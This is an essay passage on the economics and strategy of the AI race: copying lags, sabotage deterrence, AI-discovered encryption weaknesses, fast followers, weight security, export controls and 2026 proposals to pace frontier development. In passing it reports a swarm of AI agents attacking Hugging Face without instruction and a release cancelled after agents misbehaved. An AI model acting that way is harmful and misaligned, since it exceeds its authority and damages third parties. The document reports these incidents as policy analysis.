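Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it should build it. An agreement that both sides can verify could change this by reducing the chance that China builds superintelligence to less than 10 percent.

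Their argument is strongest against a state that wants a large, visible and decisive lead. A lead of a few months that rivals expect to close is less likely to provoke an attack, but is also much less useful. Rivals could still misjudge which kind of lead they face.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If any state tries to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, covertly if possible, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. No state tries, because each expects this response.

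If MAIM worked, it would remove the incentive to sprint ahead, however long copying takes. But rivals would have to notice a dangerous project in time and roughly agree on what counts as one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that better security could rule out sabotage and leave missiles as the only threat. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a forbidden model there. They also expect better chips and algorithms to keep reducing the computing power needed for advanced AI, until large data centres are no longer essential. Deterrence would then only have delayed the technology.

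Cheap copying limits sabotage in another way. An attacker can interrupt a model's training, but once the weights exist, the owner can store copies in many places. Destroying one data centre then reduces the number of AI workers the owner can run, but not the model's capability. A state that relies on sabotage therefore has to act before the model is finished, when it is least sure what the model will be able to do.

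### Hacking, where leads last months

Hacking is the clearest current example of an advantage measured in months. The tools need no factories, so the leader has them to itself only until rivals copy them. The best open-weight models have recently been about five to seven months behind the leaders at hacking.

The leading companies have tried to use that time for defence. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter saying organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*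 (2026) quotes the letter's phrase "a limited window", and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the letter also calls this period "the defenders' window".

Defenders can do a lot in a few months if they only have to update a browser, but replacing old equipment in a hospital or water plant takes much longer. For these organisations, a few months' lead in finding flaws may be worth little unless somebody helps them fix the flaws faster.

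An attacker also has trouble making such a lead last, because exploiting a flaw can reveal it and allow the victim to repair it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even states with leading cyber forces have carried out few very damaging attacks in wartime. Most of that record predates AI that can build attacks by itself, so it may understate what these states could do now.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

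On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a discovery that could matter for longer. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch their systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

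OpenAI, Anthropic and the government have not said which standards the weaknesses affect, or whether the discovery breaks those standards or only weakens the assumptions behind them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The discovery is separate from theoretical work on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic published a few days earlier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of it through classified channels, and the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

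Finding a serious weakness first could be very valuable to an attacker. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a US National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. A state that could break a widely used encryption method for only six months might read years of stored messages in that time. It would keep those secrets after its rival changed the encryption and everyone else found the same weakness, and this lasting gain would not require any factories or battles. Nobody has said publicly whether the December discoveries would allow this.

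However, two companies found weaknesses independently, so an attacker could not count on being alone for long. The announcement may shorten that time further because rivals now know that AI can do this, even if they don't know how, as was the case with OpenAI's o1. Both companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop similar attacks.

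For defenders, the value of being first depends on how fast they can change their encryption. Suppose a hostile state finds a way to exploit the same weaknesses at the end of June 2027, and everyone finishes the switch at the end of the period they have been given:

| Systems | Deadline for the switch | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | None |
| Most important US government systems, for exchanging keys | 2030 | 3½ years |
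| Most important US government systems, for digital signatures | 2031 | 4½ years |
| All US agencies | 2035 | 8½ years |

The government set these deadlines in June with quantum computers in mind, and the NSA has since urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Some users are ahead of schedule, and Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. Still, a warning that comes a few months ahead of an attacker gives a rich technology company enough time but a whole government far too little. It also can't protect messages that an adversary has already stored.

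The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July that AI was getting good at finding weaknesses in cryptographic methods at the best possible moment, because engineers were already replacing the old methods and choosing new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the mathematical problems that the new methods could rely on.

This kind of defence is also an exception to the rule that security is relative. Anybody can use the public post-quantum standards, and two rival states that adopt them can both keep their secrets better. Rival companies can benefit in the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly supported the government's call to upgrade despite competing fiercely, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). But because everyone shares the benefit, whoever finds the weakness first receives only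 a small share of it, as Arrow would have predicted.

An attacker's benefit, by contrast, depends on others not knowing. The US government has told everyone that something is wrong without saying what. That gives defenders a reason to act, but it may also give the few governments that know the details an advantage over anyone slow to switch. Whitehouse said exploiting the discovery would remain "the domain of national security".

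Anthropic and OpenAI defend their research by saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that "American labs are not the only research labs". These arguments support looking for weaknesses before an enemy does, but only partly support racing to build more capable models. Suppose a government will finish its switch at the end of 2030, and a rival learns enough from American progress to find each weakness six months after the Americans do. If the Americans find a weakness at the end of 2026, the government is exposed for three and a half years. If they move more slowly and find it a year later, the government is exposed for two and a half. The earlier discovery helps only if the warning speeds up the switch by more than a year. But if the rival would have found the weakness in mid-2027 on its own, moving more slowly would give up the warning without shortening the exposure.

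## Conduct: what firms and governments do when copying is cheap

If finishing second were nearly as good as finishing first, some companies and governments would choose to finish second and save money. In 2025 Microsoft said this was its plan.

### Microsoft as a follower

In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC that building models "three or six months behind" the best ones had advantages. According to NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*, which carried the interview, he called this working "off-frontier" and described the strategy as playing "a very tight second". He said that waiting was cheaper and that building the best model first would duplicate other companies' work at great expense.

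This is the case for being a fast follower, made by a company that could afford to lead. But Microsoft was mostly buying from the leader. It had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI and could use OpenAI's models in its own products. Microsoft's Copilot assistant had a feature similar to o1 within weeks of OpenAI releasing it.

Microsoft also had little choice. Until late 2025 its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing frontier AI on its own, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI chief says the company wants to "eliminate" what it pays*. A new agreement lifted the restriction and let Microsoft keep its licence to OpenAI's work until 2032. In November 2025 Microsoft formed a team to build its own frontier models.

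In April 2026 Suleyman still saw "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier", because Microsoft could use early versions of the best models in its own development work. Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't mind following the leader on AI*, suspected he was making the best of a bad position. By June, Suleyman was saying Microsoft had the resources to make sure it caught up. He told Semafor, in *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*, that it would do so without distilling anyone else's models. The company was also designing its own chips. One of the seven models it announced that month matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a coding benchmark, but Anthropic had already released two better ones.

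In October, Suleyman told staff that Microsoft's new base model, MAI-Base-2, was better than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train. A base model is the product of the first and most expensive stage of training. The comparison relied on confidential information about OpenAI's models, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider story. Investors hardly reacted (Ehsan, *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's*, 2026). A month later OpenAI released GPT-6.2, so Microsoft may have caught up with a model that was about to be replaced.

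The strategy lasted about a year, but it's not obvious that Microsoft now wants to be first. It has clearly given up depending on suppliers. Suleyman said in June that Microsoft paid Anthropic a lot of money and wanted to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". Cost had also been Microsoft's reason for following in 2025. Ali Farhadi, the head of its Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission. In July, Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, advised companies to choose how much performance they wanted for their money.

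Both decisions can make sense, because the cost of a licence rises with use. Suppose a company pays $1 for AI work that would cost 40 cents on its own model, and that keeping such a model near the frontier costs $3 billion a year. Building its own model saves money only once its yearly licence bill passes $5 billion. The figures are invented, but they suggest why a company that puts AI into everything it sells might stop licensing while a lighter user continues.

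### Others that license or adapt

Apple is the best-known example of a firm that licenses another company's model instead of spending heavily on its own. It decided to base a new Siri on Google's Gemini partly out of necessity, having postponed its own upgrade in March 2025 because the work fell short. Bloomberg reported that the licence would cost about $1 billion a year. Apple has kept working on its own models and could have spent far more on them, but chose not to.

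Anysphere built its main coding model on one of Moonshot's and holds its own copy of the weights, so it is better protected than a licensee like Apple.

Some governments also start from models that others have built. Singapore's national programme trained its first SEA-LION language models from scratch in 2023, then switched to adapting open-weight models, first Meta's Llama, then Google's Gemma and, from November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen as well. It has kept to this approach without ever depending on one supplier for long. A country of six million people could hardly have paid to compete at the frontier, so Singapore had little choice but to follow.

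Elsewhere, developers have built on foreign models before training their own. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on the Chinese model Qwen, and a few months later it replaced Qwen with a base model it had trained itself. The Indian start-up Sarvam, which the government had chosen to build a national model, first adapted a French model and then trained its own. Both countries wanted to be independent of foreign developers rather than to overtake OpenAI, and that goal gave them a reason to build a model but no reason to hurry.

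China is harder to classify. In August 2025, its government set targets for AI use across the economy, including 70 percent adoption of some kinds of AI product by 2027. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are interested in goals other than building the most capable model because of both constraints on the industry and official policy. If American companies could freely sell chips to China, the developers' response would show how much of this interest is a choice.

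### What the spending shows

The leading American companies seem to be investing heavily rather than waiting to copy rivals. In February 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion, and Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, up from $91 billion in 2025.

However, capital spending is poor evidence that a company is racing to be first. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year when Suleyman was recommending second place. It needed the data centres to run OpenAI's models for its customers. Followers also have to buy chips, and a company convinced that every model would soon be free might put all its money into data centres.

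How companies use the chips is more informative. OpenAI devoted about half of its 2025 computing power to research and training while making large losses. That would be hard to justify if it expected rivals to take nearly all the benefit. But OpenAI could still be hoping for only a few profitable months with each new model, as in the example where a four-month copying lag encourages more frequent releases.

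### Keeping rivals out

Companies also spend money to make their models harder to copy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 new security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits rely on the weights being large. Kimi K3's weights, for example, are about 1,500 gigabytes. A thief could remove a file that size in about four hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need about 17 days at 1 megabyte a second, during which somebody might detect the theft. OpenAI tightened its security at about the same time. The Financial Times reported that the company had introduced fingerprint scans and limited which staff could learn about new models.

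Distillation is harder to stop, because the imitator can pose as a customer. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that were majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they were based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic must have thought that delaying imitators was worth at least that much, unless its main reason was national security, which it also cited.

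The US government joined in after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 21 July 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions on Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". The next day Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model undetected. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supports sanctions for large-scale fraud but thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Fedasiuk also expects that stopping the fraud would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

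A developer that keeps its weights can withdraw a model even after selling it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) describes how, in June 2026, action by the US government took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. Nobody could have done that to Kimi K3, which anyone can download and keep. The shutdown also suggests that the government did not think every week of progress was precious.

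Some developers that used to publish their weights now hold back their best models. Alibaba has released most of its Qwen models openly, but it kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed at its release in September 2025. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta, whose Llama models had done the most to make open weights popular, would have to be careful about what it published. A company that is behind loses little by giving its model away and takes sales from the leader, but it has more to lose once customers will pay for the model. Much of today's cheap copying may therefore depend on the developers of open models being behind.

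### Export controls in both directions

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would also have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped it in May, two days before companies had to comply. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing than that, so the rule would not have covered them unless officials had lowered the threshold. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

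Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. A delay still helps the leader because it lengthens the copying lag.

China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese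 AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

A country would not need such rules if it had nothing worth copying. But the draft does not block the two easiest ways to copy a Chinese model, which are downloading published weights and training on a hosted model's answers.

| Measure | What it keeps from rivals | What still gets through |
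|---|---|---|
| Selling access instead of weights | The file itself | Answers, which rivals can train on |
| Account checks and bans | Some of those answers | Answers bought through other customers |
| Guarding the weights | Stolen copies | Methods, and staff who change jobs |
| US chip controls | Hardware to train and run models | Smuggled chips and ones rented abroad |
| China's draft controls | Restricted models for use abroad | Open weights, websites and apps |

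These measures make AI more excludable, though it remains non-rival. The copying lag is therefore partly a result of policy. The current lag of four or seven months reflects today's security, export rules and willingness of Chinese companies to publish their weights. It could be much longer in a few years if governments and companies became stricter about all three, or close to zero if someone stole the weights of the best model. Anyone who argues from the current lag that racing is pointless assumes that these policies will stay roughly as they are. As the economic theory suggested, tighter security may also give close rivals more reason to race.

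### Proposals to slow down

In September 2026 several of the people racing to build advanced AI asked to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common (Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, employees of all the main Western laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement had nearly 1,400 signatures by the middle of the month.

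On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without being told to. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

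Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't limit its speed. The limits on speed were to come through coordination, as one would expect from a company that thinks it would lose too much if it slowed down alone. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea within a day, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already opposed slowing down (Parekh 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*). Trump wasn't interested, and China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering".

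Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing need not end the United States' lead. Whether the lead would last depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models and chips. If none of it did, American developers working at half speed would lose a seven-month lead in 14 months, which is within the period Amodei has in mind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wants the United States to maintain its export controls. Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". The plan assumes that followers depend on the leader's discoveries and on American hardware, so that slowing the leader slows them too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United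 States has enough of an advantage to take precautions, and supports the three chip-control bills that Amodei endorsed. But Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's wish to set an example on safety doesn't justify its effort to stay first, because a company can set that example from second place.

Parrack, whose case for pacing rests on American computing power, assumes the opposite about copying. In Parrack's view, the American lead in research is an illusion as long as China can distil the models or steal the weights, and a slower pace would give companies time to secure them. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast, so research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's speed with 29 percent of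 its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

Parrack calculates that if China put half its computing power into research and one American project matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power as China left over for running AI. If four American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would be 14, which hardly affects the argument. Parrack adds that racing also wastes time. OpenAI lost weeks or months when it had to pause training and cancel a release after its agents misbehaved.

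Critics of the plan mostly expect China to keep advancing its AI whatever the Americans do. Leavy (2026) makes the point in the title *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks such critics misjudge what China can do. Vagle's comparison is with the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, though the Soviets turned out to have only a few.

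In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what a lead consists of, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Without answers to these questions, nobody can say how much speed is worth giving up. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubt that China would sign an agreement that left it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling to secure a deal that binds both sides. If they are right, copying has not made second place acceptable to China, the country that copies most. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, are more hopeful. Singer suspects that China's refusal reflects its current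 relations with the United States and could change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. Leicht warns that nearly all the risk would remain if even one major developer refused to slow down.

A common pace also suits whoever is ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), who would not trust the industry to regulate itself, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A rival has reason to look closely at any rule that would make the leader harder to overtake, though Amodei's motives don't settle whether the plan is sound.

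### Racing, and having a reason to race

Nearly everyone in this dispute assumes there is a race, because companies are plainly going as fast as they can. Katja Grace questions that inference in a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet about AI as a Trojan horse race. Grace argues that many people building AI very fast doesn't show that speed serves their own interests. Grace imagines several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get theirs in. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't learn which is in its own horse by watching another city hurry.

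The distinction matters because people use the race to justify moving fast despite great harm to others. They also use it to justify giving up on coordination, arguing that rivals have too much to gain from racing to be talked out of it. Both justifications require the incentives to be real. If rivals are merely mistaken about them, somebody might persuade them to stop.

Heavy spending, secrecy and export controls show that companies and governments believe it is worth being ahead. Their beliefs deserve some weight because they know things that outsiders don't. But the companies we see racing are the ones that made the highest estimates of what being ahead is worth. Suppose ten companies would each lose 5 units by racing, and each estimates its return with a typical error of 10 units in either direction. About three of the ten will conclude that racing is profitable, and those three will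 build the laboratories.

Companies in an older industry would have run out of money after making this mistake. Investors still cover some AI developers' losses, and no government has yet had to find out how much a lead of a few months is worth.
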